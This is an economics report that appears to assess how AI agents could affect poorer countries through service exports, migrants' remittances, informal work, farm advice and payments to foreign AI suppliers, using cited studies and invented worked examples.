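### Delayed collapse or adaptation

Long contracts may only be delaying a collapse in service exports. In an invented example, an exporter earns $100 million a year from five-year contracts, a fifth of which end each year. In the first year, every client whose contract ends renews at 30 percent less. This costs the exporter $6 million, but it wins $12 million of new work, so revenue grows by 6 percent. In the second year, AI agents have improved. Half of the clients whose contracts end leave, the other half again get 30 percent off, and no new work arrives. Revenue falls by 13 percent. An industry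 can therefore look healthy until a year before it shrinks. The contracts also now protect exporters less. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes clients who renegotiate before the renewal date.

Most of the reassuring evidence is also old by the standards of AI. India's export figures end in March 2026, the Philippine figures in December 2025 and the freelance data in 2024, so none of them can show the effect of agents that can do a week's programming work. Multinationals' own offices in India may be less safe than their growth suggests, because a company that employs its staff directly can replace them without waiting for a contract to end. Healthy sales are also weak evidence of safety, since Chile's nitrate exports were still strong in 1928, shortly before they collapsed.

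Those who expect the sector to adapt can point to its recent growth. If prices fell across Indian services while the value of exports rose by 13 percent, clients must have bought considerably more work. Mid-sized companies are growing fast because they use AI, and TCS says that new work has so far made up for the price cuts. Nomura thinks that price cuts have stopped accelerating and could start to ease within two or three quarters. It expects AI projects to grow from about 10 percent of the sector's business to 15–20 percent by the end of fiscal 2028, because large companies will still need someone to connect AI to their systems.

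Cheaper service may also attract customers who have never used offshore staff. The World Bank notes that good machine translation could make more services tradable, for instance between a Filipino accountant and a Japanese shopkeeper who share no language. Philippine companies could sell more specialised work, such as financial analysis, healthcare administration and the supervision of automated systems.

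Analysts also disagree about timing. The brokerage Systematix expects AI to put more pressure on prices in the near to medium term before new demand offsets it, according to Webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Systematix and Nomura both assume that the new demand will be for work that people do. This assumption is the weakest part of the case for adaptation, because connecting AI to a client's systems is largely a software task, and agents are improving fastest at software. The case for collapse depends on clients no longer buying, but so far the clear examples of that come from freelance platforms and from executives who report losing some work, while the national totals are still rising.

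Better data could settle much of this within a year or two.

| What to measure | If the collapse is only delayed | If the sector is adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, calls or projects sold, counted separately from their price | Volume drops as contracts end | Volume grows faster than prices fall |
| Contracts that come up for renewal | Clients leave or send much less work | Clients renew and add new services |
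| Graduates hired by large firms, mid-sized firms and multinationals' offices | Hiring falls at all three | Mid-sized firms and multinationals make up for the large firms |
| Staff in multinationals' Indian offices | Numbers fall while the parent company grows | Numbers keep growing |
| Exposed work for clients outside the United States | It shrinks too | It grows |

Contract renewals and graduate hiring should change first, and the dollar value of exports will probably change last, because existing contracts keep bringing in money after clients have decided to leave.

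## Migrants' earnings and remittances

Far more families depend on money sent home by migrants than on call-centre work done for customers abroad. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, estimates that 220 million people living abroad support about 1.1 billion relatives, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). In 2025 they sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries, usually $300 to $400 at a time, nine or ten times a year. The World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home* gives a total of $653 billion for 2024. Remittances exceed 10 percent of GDP in 23 countries, and in nine they bring in more than all exports of goods and services, according to a summary of the UN study by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026).

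### How a lost job abroad reaches the family

AI could replace some migrants directly, such as an Indian programmer in California who loses his job to a coding agent, but it could also reduce the earnings of migrants whose jobs it cannot do. A Filipino maid in Dubai might lose her job because the accountant who employs her has lost his. Local people who can no longer find office work may apply for jobs that migrants now do. A government facing rising unemployment may also stop issuing work visas.

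What a migrant can send home each month is roughly

*remittance = pay − living costs abroad − savings*

Suppose a migrant maid earns $500 a month, lives on $200 and sends home $300. If her pay falls by a fifth and her living costs stay the same, she can send only $200, a third less. If 100,000 migrants are in the same position, their country loses $120 million a year in foreign exchange. If she loses her job and has to go home, her family loses the whole $300 and has another adult to feed while she looks for local work. Any savings she has can delay these losses.

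### Insurance against trouble at home

A drought in the Philippines does not reduce a maid's pay in Dubai, so she can send extra money when her family's harvest fails. *Are Remittances Insurance?* (Yang and Choi 2007) found that remittances replaced about 60 percent of the income that migrants' families lost because of unusual rainfall. Rainfall affects farms in the Philippines but not wages overseas, so the study could separate the effect of lost income on remittances from the reverse effect, in which a family earns less at home because it receives more from abroad.

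Remittances insure a family against hardship at home only while the migrant is earning. If a disruption in the host country stops those earnings, the family loses both its regular transfer and the extra help it would have received in a bad year.

Ordinary booms and slumps abroad seem to matter less. *External Demand, Domestic Monetary Conditions, and Remittance Dynamics in Nepal* (2026) combined growth in the countries where Nepalis work into a single index. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with extra remittances worth about 0.25 percent of Nepal's GDP. Remittances exceed a quarter of GDP, according to IR Insider, so this is an increase of about 1 percent in what migrants send. The estimate comes from years when host countries kept needing foreign workers, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped needing them.

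### Adding remittances to AI exposure

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated how far countries are exposed to AI through their migrants. They first calculated the exposure of each country's own workers:

*nᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ × eⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ*

Here *cᵢⱼ* is the number of people in country *i* who work in occupation *j*, and *eⱼ* is that occupation's exposure score from the International Labour Organization's index. If three-quarters of a country's workers farm (score 0.15) and a quarter work in offices (score 0.45), the country's exposure is 0.225. Across 141 countries, exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg.

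Murugan and colleagues then used World Bank estimates of where each country's remittances come from to account for exposure in those source countries. This adjustment raised the measured exposure of 18 of 19 countries where remittances are worth at least 10 percent of GDP. Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, for example, receive about a quarter of GDP in remittances, more than four-fifths of it from the United States. American workers have an exposure of 0.323, compared with 0.231 to 0.251 for workers in those three countries.

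Including the host country almost always raises the score, because exposure rises with national income and migrants usually move to richer countries. It would make little difference to Uganda, whose migrants mostly live in neighbouring countries such as Kenya and Tanzania, according to *Debt relief and remittances can offset foreign aid cuts for most countries* (2026). Workers there are about as exposed to AI as Ugandans are. Wages are also low, which limits how much Ugandan migrants can send home in an emergency.

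### Tajikistan's score

Murugan and colleagues treat Tajikistan as their clearest example of exposure to AI through remittances. Its own workers' exposure score is 0.222, lower than in about four-fifths of the countries measured. But most of its remittances come from Russia, where the score is 0.298, and some come from Germany, where it is 0.333. With remittances included, Tajikistan's score rises to 0.300, higher than the direct exposure of about three-quarters of countries.

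They do not print a formula for this step, but 0.300 is about what one gets by averaging the scores of the countries the money comes from. The figure therefore seems to describe the exposure of Tajikistan's remittances, not of its income as a whole. A combined score could give remittances a weight of 47.9 percent, their size relative to GDP in 2024:

*0.521 × 0.222 + 0.479 × 0.300 ≈ 0.26*

This score is close to those of Jordan and Egypt, near the middle of the ranking. Remittances still make Tajikistan more exposed, but by about half as much.

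The abstract gives a different share of GDP, 37 percent, for remittances from Russia alone. In the main text, Russia accounts for 79 percent of all remittances, and 79 percent of 47.9 is about 38, so the two figures are roughly consistent. The 47.9 percent figure also includes wages that short-term workers bring home themselves, according to Marginal Revolution's *Tajikistan fact of the day* (2026).

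Russia's share is uncertain. The World Bank estimated it from where migrants live, without records of transfers, and the estimate dates from 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine changed where Tajiks go to work. Clemens (2026) published newer estimates in *The Geography of Remittances*, but warns that information about remittances has worsened in recent years.

### The jobs migrants do

A more serious weakness is that the calculation uses the average worker in the host country, so it assigns a Tajik bricklayer in Moscow the same exposure as a Moscow accountant. AI can already do much of the accountant's work but very little of the bricklayer's, and Murugan and colleagues themselves find that exposure is lowest in occupations that need strength and stamina.

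Yang (2008), in *International Migration, Remittances and Household Investment*, shows how much migrants' jobs can differ from those typical of the host country. Among 1,832 Filipinos working abroad in 1997, 31 percent were production workers, 31 percent domestic servants and 12 percent ships' crew. Only 4 percent did clerical work, and 11 percent had professional or technical jobs. The most common host country was Saudi Arabia, with 28 percent of the workers, but Murugan and colleagues have no exposure score for it.

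A better measure would use the migrants' own occupations. To take an example with invented scores, suppose that 70 percent of a country's migrants do building or farm work, with an exposure score of 0.15, and the rest do jobs with a score of 0.35. Their average exposure is 0.21. If Tajik migrants in Russia had this mix of jobs, counting remittances would slightly lower Tajikistan's exposure, so using the right occupations could reverse the result.

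Migrants' earnings also depend on the finances of the people who hire them. A maid depends on her employer's salary, and a builder on people who can afford new houses. If AI makes a host country richer, its residents may hire more of both. If many office workers lose their jobs, demand for maids and builders could fall even though no machine can replace them. An index built from the tasks in each job cannot measure these changes in demand.

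Robots would remove much of the protection from AI that manual work now gives. A robot that could lay bricks, clean a house or pick fruit would compete with the migrants who send much of the remittances. Employers would probably buy robots first where wages are high. Suppose a robot does the work of one builder, costs $60,000, lasts five years and needs $6,000 of maintenance a year. At $18,000 a year, it would be cheaper than a builder who earns $30,000 in the United States but three times as expensive as one who earns $6,000 in the Gulf. Gulf employers would buy robots too if the price fell far enough.

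Robots would probably spread more slowly than software, since factories have to build each one and somebody has to repair it. That would give migrants and their governments more time to adapt than office workers might get. Care work could last longer still, because it takes physical skill and many families would not trust a machine alone with a parent.

### Filipino families after 1997

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 came close to a natural experiment on migrants' pay, because Filipinos worked in dozens of countries whose currencies moved by very different amounts. Within about a year, the US dollar and the main Gulf currencies rose about 50 percent against the Philippine peso. The Japanese yen rose 32 percent and the Taiwanese dollar 26 percent, while the Korean won fell 4 percent. A maid in Riyadh could therefore send home many more pesos without a pay rise, but a factory worker in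 Seoul could not.

Yang followed 1,646 households that had someone abroad before the crisis, and compared changes in their lives with changes in the migrant's currency.

| Outcome for the family | Change when the migrant's currency gained 10 percent |
|---|---|
| Pesos received from abroad | 6 percent more |
| Spending on education | 5.5 percent more |
| Children aged 10–17 who were mainly students | 1 percentage point more |
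| Paid and unpaid work per child aged 10–17 | 13 minutes less a week, from an average of 66 minutes |
| Families that started a new kind of business | 1.4 percentage points more |
| Everyday consumption | No clear change |

When the currency they earned rose 10 percent against their home currency, migrants sent home nearly 4 percent less of it, keeping part of the gain abroad. They may also send a larger share of their pay when its value at home falls, which would reduce the loss. But some go home instead. Yang (2006) estimated that a 10 percent rise in the foreign currency's value reduced the share of migrants returning within a year by 1.4 percentage points.

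Nearly all of these changes were gains, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of losses. The families were also fairly well off. Half were in the richest quarter of the population by income per person, and only 7 percent were in the poorest quarter. They could spend extra pesos on school fees or a business. But remittances made up 40 percent of their income on average, and a family that lost them all would probably have to cut everyday spending too.

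Khanna, Murathanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Abundance from Abroad*, followed whole provinces for up to two decades after the same crisis. They worked out how much each province stood to gain by multiplying its migrant income from each country by the change in that country's currency, and adding up the results:

*shock to a province = Σ (migrant income per resident from each country × change in that country's currency)*

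In 1995, migrants from Bulacan province working in Japan earned 3,540 pesos per resident of the province, while those from Leyte earned 332. The yen's rise was therefore worth about 1,130 pesos per resident in Bulacan and 106 in Leyte.

By 2009–2015 the initial gain in migrant income had grown more than sixfold, as provinces that gained more sent more and better-educated workers abroad. A one-standard-deviation shock also raised income earned inside the province by 6.5 percent, and this increase made up about three-quarters of the total long-run gain. Families had invested in small businesses and education, and the share of residents with a college degree rose by 0.42 percentage points.

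If losses worked the same way, a lasting fall in migrants' pay would eventually cost a province about three pesos of local income for every peso of migrant income lost. The damage may be smaller, because people keep the education they already have when remittances stop, and a shop may survive on local customers. The next generation would lose more, because fewer families could pay for college or for sending someone abroad.

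### Returns from the Gulf and Russia's downturns

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 forced more than a million foreign workers to leave the two countries. After Yemen's government declined to support the American-led coalition, Saudi Arabia withdrew the privileges that had let Yemenis live and work there, and roughly 800,000 went home within months. About 300,000 people, most of them Palestinians, moved to Jordan from Kuwait and its neighbours.

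Many of the families who came to Jordan had done skilled work and brought savings with them. Their house-building set off a construction boom that helped the economy grow by more than 10 percent in 1992. Most of the returning Yemenis had done manual work and had less money, and many settled in makeshift camps around the port of Hodeidah. Yemen lost foreign aid at the same time as remittances, so the lost jobs may not explain all of its hardship, but the contrast with Jordan suggests that returning migrants' savings matter a great deal.

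Remittances to Tajikistan have fallen sharply twice because of economic trouble in Russia. They dropped by about 30 percent in 2009, after the global financial crisis, and by about a third in dollar terms in 2015, after the rouble lost much of its value. Even a builder who kept his job and his rouble wage could send home far fewer dollars in 2015.

Remittances to Tajikistan recovered both times. Eurasianet reported that the World Bank expected them to pass their pre-crisis level by 2011. In 2024 they reached 49 percent of GDP, up from 39 percent a year earlier, according to the World Bank's *Tajikistan Economic Update 2025* (2025). Tajik workers could recover their earnings because Russian employers still needed builders. If robots or unemployed Russians had taken the jobs, a stronger rouble would not have restored their earnings.

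These totals are a poor guide to how families managed. Asia-Plus' *Income from migrant remittances has played a significant role in reducing poverty* (2024) reports that 42 percent of Tajik households had a migrant member, but only 18 percent received remittances in 2023. Some migrants probably carried their wages home at the end of the season, and others may have sent nothing. A government that compensated only families with recorded transfers could miss many that had lost income.

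### Why the money kept coming in 2020

In April 2020 the World Bank expected remittances to poorer countries to fall by about 20 percent that year because of the pandemic. They fell by only 1.7 percent, according to a later World Bank estimate that the Tashkent Times reprinted. The change varied widely by region, with a rise of 5.2 percent in South Asia and a fall of 13.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, according to a World Bank table.

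Recorded remittances held up during lockdowns partly because many migrants worked in farming, health care and delivery, which continued, and some received emergency payments from host governments. Others used their savings to help relatives. The total may also have held up because border closures meant that migrants who used to carry cash home had to send it through banks and apps, where statisticians could count it. Their families may have received no more than usual, even though more of the money was recorded.

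Migrants can live on savings through a few bad months, but not through a permanent loss of work, which AI could cause. Host governments might pay their own unemployed citizens and exclude foreigners, as many already do. If office workers lost their jobs first, migrants in manual jobs might keep theirs at first but lose them later, when their employers had less to spend.

### American restrictions and a temporary surge

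Fear of losing work can increase remittances at first. Latin America and the Caribbean received a record $173.7 billion in remittances in 2025, 7.3 percent more than the year before, although the United States was tightening immigration enforcement. *Remittance Growth* (Ramos, 2026) reports that remittances to El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras together rose 20 percent that year. The Inter-American Development Bank attributes much of the regional increase to migrants who worked longer hours and sent home their savings because they were worried about the future. It expects slower growth in 2026, since migrants cannot send the same savings twice.

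Mexico was the only major recipient in the region where remittances fell. Nearshore Americas reports that more than 4 percent of people who used to send money there had stopped, and new senders did not make up for them. If AI threatened migrants' jobs, a central bank might likewise see remittances rise and conclude that nothing was wrong.

The United States has introduced a 1 percent tax on remittances that people send in cash. It adds $3 to a $300 transfer, and migrants can avoid it by paying from a bank account. Ordinary fees are much higher, averaging 6.4 percent worldwide for sending $200 in early 2025 and nearly 9 percent for sending it to sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN's economic department (UN DESA, 2025). Losing a job or the right to work would reduce a migrant's transfers far more than the tax does.

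### Gulf workers and the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran has reduced demand for migrant labour in the Gulf, which employs many South Asians and Filipinos. In October the World Bank forecast that Gulf economies would shrink by 4.3 percent in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war*. *World Bank says Middle East economy to contract 2.1% in 2026* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Qatar was heading for its worst year in five decades. The IMF expected the Gulf to shrink by 4.8 percent, and Hayat and Siddiqui (2026), in *Gulf Recession Forecast Puts Pakistan's Remittance Lifeline at Risk*, point out that Pakistan also faces inflation of 9.9 percent. Pakistani families could therefore receive less money from relatives in the Gulf just as food and fuel become more expensive.

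The clearest effect of the Iran conflict so far is on people who had planned to migrate for work. MEED's *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* (2026) found early signs of a sharp fall in departures from the main sending countries, and Nepal temporarily stopped issuing labour permits for 12 countries in the Middle East. Remittances have reacted more slowly. In August, Guay's *OFW remittances face a slowdown as global uncertainties grow* (2026) reported only that money sent home by overseas Filipinos might be slowing.

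Remittances depend on how many migrants are abroad, and that number changes gradually:

*workers abroad next year = workers abroad now − returns + new departures*

Suppose a country has 100,000 workers in the Gulf. Each year two-fifths of them come home when their contracts end, and 40,000 others replace them. If the number of replacements falls to 20,000 a year, the total will drop to 80,000 after one year, 68,000 after two and about 61,000 after three, and eventually settle at 50,000, even if employers dismiss no one.

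If the war ends this year, the World Bank expects a strong recovery in 2027, and Gulf employers may soon start hiring again. If they stopped recruiting because of AI or robots, the decline would continue for years, and remittance statistics would at first show only part of it. Governments could see it earlier in the number of new labour contracts, which countries such as the Philippines already record.

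## Jobs and incomes inside poorer countries

In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90 percent of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank's 2026 *World Development Report*, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Most of these businesses are in farming, shopkeeping, food and lodging, where AI can so far do little of the work. Office workers are a small minority, but they earn more than most people and spend part of their pay on drivers, cooks and goods from market stalls. If AI reduces office workers' incomes, street sellers could lose income too, even though AI can't do their jobs.

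### How researchers measure exposure

Researchers start with a list of the tasks in each occupation. They score how well AI could do each task, average the scores, and count the people in occupations with high scores. One well-known index scores tasks by whether a language model could do them as well as a person in less than half the time. Another compares what AI applications can do, such as recognising images, with the abilities a job requires.

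The World Bank compared six versions of these indexes and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91, so the indexes broadly agree on which occupations are more exposed. But the number of jobs that count as exposed depends heavily on the share of a job's tasks that AI must affect. In Chile, Mexico and Peru, about three-quarters of jobs count as exposed if the threshold is a tenth of tasks, but between 6 and 20 percent do if it is two-fifths.

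*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study for the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank, uses an ILO index that scores nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. The scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers, experts' judgments and the output of AI models. For each occupation, the index records the average task score and how much the scores vary.

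In an invented example, a data clerk and an office manager each have five tasks, scored by their exposure to AI. The clerk's tasks score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, so AI could do all of them fairly well and the job is at risk of automation. The manager's tasks score 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. She could hand the first two to AI and spend more time on the rest, which would make her more productive. American evidence that Gmyrek and colleagues cite supports this distinction, since demand for workers fell where average exposure was high but rose where the scores varied more.

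When it launched the *World Development Report*, the World Bank (2026) estimated that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. The shares of jobs that AI could make more productive are much closer, at 16.2 percent in poorer countries and 18.7 percent in richer ones. Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that could become more productive for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in richer countries.

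Even these figures may be too high for poorer countries, because the index is based on the assumption that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues checked this assumption against skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in poorer countries did less analysis and more manual and routine work than workers in the same occupations in rich countries. A secretary who spends half the day carrying paper files is harder to replace with software, but she gains less from using it.

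Exposure scores reflect what AI can do now. The World Bank calculates that about a quarter of jobs in low- and middle-income countries will be exposed by 2035 if AI improves at a moderate pace, and more than half if it also learns to do routine manual work.

### Why losses may come before gains

Gmyrek and colleagues estimated jobs' exposure to AI in 135 countries, which have about two-thirds of the world's workers, and examined internet access in 49 of them. In those 49 countries, AI could make 442 million jobs more productive, but 67 million of those jobs are held by people without internet access. The share without access is much larger in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people who hold them are online. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

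People whose jobs AI could automate are usually online already, even in poor countries. In low-income countries, 72 percent of university graduates in such jobs have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption sooner than the gains. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean* describes the same problem in that region. It estimates that 2 to 5 percent of jobs are at risk of full automation and 8 to 14 percent could become more productive, but that poor digital access holds back up to half of the second group, about 17 million jobs.

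People with poor internet access could still lose or gain from AI, though the case is stronger for losses. A bank can automate an accounts clerk's work whether or not she has internet at home, although her low wage gives it less reason to. Farmers and shopkeepers may not need a good connection to benefit, since some AI services answer questions over an ordinary phone call. But having access to AI does not mean that people use it. According to the World Bank, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with about 5% in lower-middle-income countries and less than 1% in low-income countries.

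Women and younger workers are more likely to hold jobs that AI could automate. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10 percent of working women hold such jobs, compared with 6 percent of men. The share is also about 10 percent among workers aged 16 to 35, but 4 percent among those aged 56 to 65. In low-income countries, the share is below 3 percent for both sexes.

Whether a worker's job is exposed to AI depends more on their education than on their country's income. In low-income countries, around a third of graduates are in jobs with some exposure to AI, and the share is only slightly higher in rich countries. In Senegal, 30 percent of workers in the richest fifth of households are in exposed jobs, compared with 6 percent in the poorest fifth.

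The first people to lose work would therefore often have savings or better-off relatives. The longer-term loss could be larger. Clerical work helped many women in today's rich countries enter paid employment, and Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI will remove this route in poorer countries before many women can take it.

### From a lost salary to the street market

When an office worker loses her salary, her family may dismiss its cook, take fewer taxis and stop buying lunch from street stalls. If she cannot find another office job, she may start selling food or driving a taxi herself, competing with people who have already lost her family's business. This is *informal work*, which usually comes without a contract, social insurance or other legal protection.

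Imagine a town with 1,000 office workers, who each earn $600 a month, and 4,000 informal workers. Office workers spend a third of their pay on informal workers' goods and services, and other customers spend $100,000 a month on them. Informal workers also spend a quarter of their own earnings on one another. On average, each informal worker earns

*earnings = outside spending ÷ (1 − 0.25) ÷ number of informal workers*

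Then AI replaces 200 of the office workers. All the figures are invented.

| Each month | Before | 200 office workers lose their jobs | They take up informal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers' spending on informal trades | $200,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Other customers' spending | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Informal workers' spending on one another | $100,000 | $86,667 | $86,667 |
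| Total informal earnings | $400,000 | $346,667 | $346,667 |
| Informal workers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| Earnings per informal worker | $100 | $87 | $83 |

Only 4 percent of the town's workers lose their jobs, but informal earnings per person fall by 17 percent. Lost customers account for about three-quarters of the fall and extra competitors for the rest. A family with one earner that needs $85 a month for food and other essentials can still manage after the layoffs, but not after the extra competitors arrive.

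Losses vary widely around the average. A cook who works for one family may lose her whole income, while a bus driver may lose only a few fares. An office worker who earned $600 before she was dismissed now earns $83, which may not cover her rent.

Average informal earnings also depend on who gets the $120,000 a month that employers save on wages. If it all goes to foreign clients and AI companies, average earnings stay at $83. If half of it goes to people in the town, and they spend a third of that on informal trades, average earnings recover to $89.

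Service trades lost customers similarly in the Wollo and Bengal famines. But grain prices also soared in Bengal. Food prices in the invented town stay the same, so its average informal worker loses far less than workers in Bengal did. Families already close to the minimum could still go hungry.

### A model of formal and informal work

The town example leaves out any growth that AI brings. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, include it in a model of a typical Latin American economy where half of all work is informal. Formal firms make goods that the country can trade abroad. They use machines and buildings *K*, workers *L* and imported AI *M*:

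*formal output = A × K⁰·⁴ × Z⁰·⁶, where Zᵃ = 0.1 × Mᵃ + 0.9 × Lᵃ and a = (σ − 1) ÷ σ*

*A* is the firms' general productivity, and *Z* is the combined contribution of AI and workers. The key number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with AI. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about *σ* percent more AI per worker.

The informal sector uses only labour and sells only within the country. A 10 percent increase in its workforce raises its output by about 6 percent. People move freely between the two sectors until both pay the same wage.

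Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate a 1 percent fall in the price of imported AI. When *σ* is 0.8, AI and workers complement each other, and formal and informal employment both rise. When *σ* is 1.5, formal employment falls slightly and informal employment rises.

If output and investment stayed fixed, formal jobs would start to fall once *σ* passed 1. In the full model they fall only above about 1.35, because cheaper AI also leads formal firms to expand and invest. If consumers can easily switch from informal to formal goods, the threshold rises to about 1.88. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values of *σ* from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible, and there are no direct estimates for Latin America. Since 1.35 falls within this range, it is unclear from the model whether cheaper AI will add or remove formal jobs.

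Wages rise in both simulations, even when AI replaces formal workers. As formal firms grow, total income rises, and people spend some of it on informal services, so informal workers earn more. The informal workers in the town example had no such new customers.

The model also makes two assumptions that favour workers. The first is that a clerk who moves into street selling earns the same wage as before, so the model leaves out the drop from $600 to $83. The second is that formal firms can sell everything they produce at the world price, so the model describes a country whose own firms adopt AI, but not one that loses export orders because foreign clients have adopted it.

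The country's external debt also falls in the baseline, whether AI replaces workers or complements them, though it falls further when AI complements them. Formal output grows more than enough to pay for the imported AI, which would leave more foreign exchange for food and fuel. If firms instead adopt more AI for reasons other than a lower price, such as fashion among managers, Montes-Rojas and colleagues expect debt to rise.

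The debt result needs checking, however, because the equations are inconsistent. The same quantity of foreign bonds counts as savings in the household's budget but as debt in the balance-of-payments equation. The paper also reports that the country's total bill for AI imports shrinks when *σ* is 1.5. But under the paper's production formula, firms would spend a larger share of a growing output on AI, so the bill should rise.

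### What has happened to jobs so far

The World Bank reports a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for work that AI can easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries. The drop in low- and middle-income countries was much smaller and not statistically significant. The Bank thinks this is mainly because firms there use AI less.

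Online job advertisements reveal little about informal work, since a family looking for a cook seldom posts one. The average also does not show losses in particular places. A study of Chinese job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 found that AI had displaced some work, especially entry-level and highly paid jobs in the larger and richer cities.

Between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries, while the least exposed sectors' share shrank. This shift mainly reflects people moving out of farming and into services. Generative AI cannot have had much effect on it, because most of the growth happened before ChatGPT's release.

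In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as finance and information technology provided only 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. If AI stops such sectors from hiring, more young people will have to look for work in farming or street trade, even if nobody loses an existing job. Youth unemployment already exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and many of the unemployed are educated.

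AI has also created some jobs, but mostly outside poorer countries. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs that called for AI skills was over five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones. In low- and middle-income countries, three software occupations accounted for 40 percent of these jobs in 2024, so such jobs are of little use to a dismissed clerk without technical training.

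Few firms the World Bank surveyed in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand expect AI to reduce their staff over the next three years. The survey covered only formal firms with at least five employees. Managers were also very unsure what AI would do. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 2 percent if it developed slowly and by 21 percent if it developed fast.

### Advice for farmers and small firms

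AI could also raise the incomes of people who have never worked in an office, such as farmers. Many farmers rarely see an agricultural adviser. In Nigeria, a single public adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. An AI service can answer a farmer's questions in her own language, using photographs of diseased leaves and information about her soil and the local weather.

The most careful evidence comes from a 2025 randomised evaluation of Ama Krushi, a phone-based advice service in the Indian state of Odisha that now reaches more than 7 million farmers under the name Krushi Samruddhi. The evaluation found that the service improved farming practices, raised harvests and reduced severe crop losses. The benefits were worth 9 to 15 times the cost.

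Advice by phone can cost as little as $0.15 per farmer a year, compared with $30 to $35 for visits in person. At $0.15, benefits of 9 to 15 times the cost come to $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer a year, or roughly $9 million to $16 million a year for 7 million farmers. This makes the service an excellent use of public money. The average gain is too small to change how a family lives, but a farmer who avoids a ruined crop gains much more. The service began in 2018 and added AI later, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from AI.

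Other programmes report much larger gains, but the evidence is weaker. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not. The World Bank warns that farmers who choose to sign up may be better managers or have more money for fertiliser, so they might have harvested more anyway. In Ethiopia, wheat yields rose by 38 percent in a programme that gave more than 50,000 farmers fertiliser advice for their own plots.

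AI advice can also do harm. A model may confidently recommend the wrong dose of pesticide, or a practice that works in Kenya's Rift Valley but not in Bihar. A family that eats what it grows could lose both its food and its income. Developers can reduce this risk by having the system use checked local information and send difficult questions to a human expert.

In an experiment in Kenya, an AI business mentor helped small business owners who were already doing well but made weaker businesses perform worse. The stronger owners asked for advice that suited their business, while the weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions. Owners who earn barely enough to live on may therefore gain least unless they also get training.

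If many farmers in one area harvest more, the price of food there may fall. Farmers with a surplus to sell would lose part of their gain, but street sellers and dismissed clerks could buy more with their earnings. In the invented town, a 3 percent fall in the cost of essentials would reduce a family's minimum from $85 to about $82.50, which the average informal worker could just afford. But if traders can sell the extra grain elsewhere at the old price, the town's families would gain little from the better harvest.

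## Prices, profits and payments abroad

A Brazilian accounting firm that replaces some of its bookkeepers with a foreign AI agent may serve more clients at a lower cost. But part of what its clients pay then goes to the AI company, and Brazil has to earn the dollars to pay it. If many local firms do the same, the country's income can fall even as it produces more.

### Paying for foreign agents

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati works through this problem in *Burning the Bridge*. His model country makes exportable goods, which it can sell abroad or use at home. It also has local services such as accounting, where AI agents can do some of the work, and personal services such as care, which only people can provide. If the country does not borrow or lend abroad,

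*domestic spending = (1 − agent share in exports) × export output ÷ (export-goods spending share + local-services spending share × agent share in local services)*

The agent shares are the fractions of each sector's revenue paid to foreign AI suppliers. The spending shares are how residents divide their spending. Export output includes the exportable goods that residents use themselves. Domestic spending equals domestic income because nobody borrows from abroad.

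In this invented example, residents spend 40 percent of their money on exportable goods, 40 percent on local services and 20 percent on personal services. Local service firms then start paying 10 percent of their revenue to foreign AI suppliers.

| Billions of dollars | No agents | Agents in local services | Export output also grows 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of exportable goods | 100 | 100 | 110 |
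| Spending on exportable goods | 100 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Spending on local services | 100 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Part of that paid to foreign AI suppliers | 0 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Spending on personal services | 50 | 45.5 | 50 |
| Total spending and income | 250 | 227.3 | 250 |

Income falls by 9 percent, or $22.7 billion, of which only $9.1 billion goes abroad. The rest is lost because dismissed workers spend less on local and personal services, which reduces other people's incomes too. Local service firms may still do more work than before if agents are cheap enough.

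The country needs 10 percent more export output to get its income back. If exporters also paid a tenth of their revenue to foreign suppliers, the required increase would be 22 percent. If export prices instead fell by a quarter and only local services used agents, it would be 47 percent. Clients of Indian software companies already want the same work for 25 to 30 percent less.

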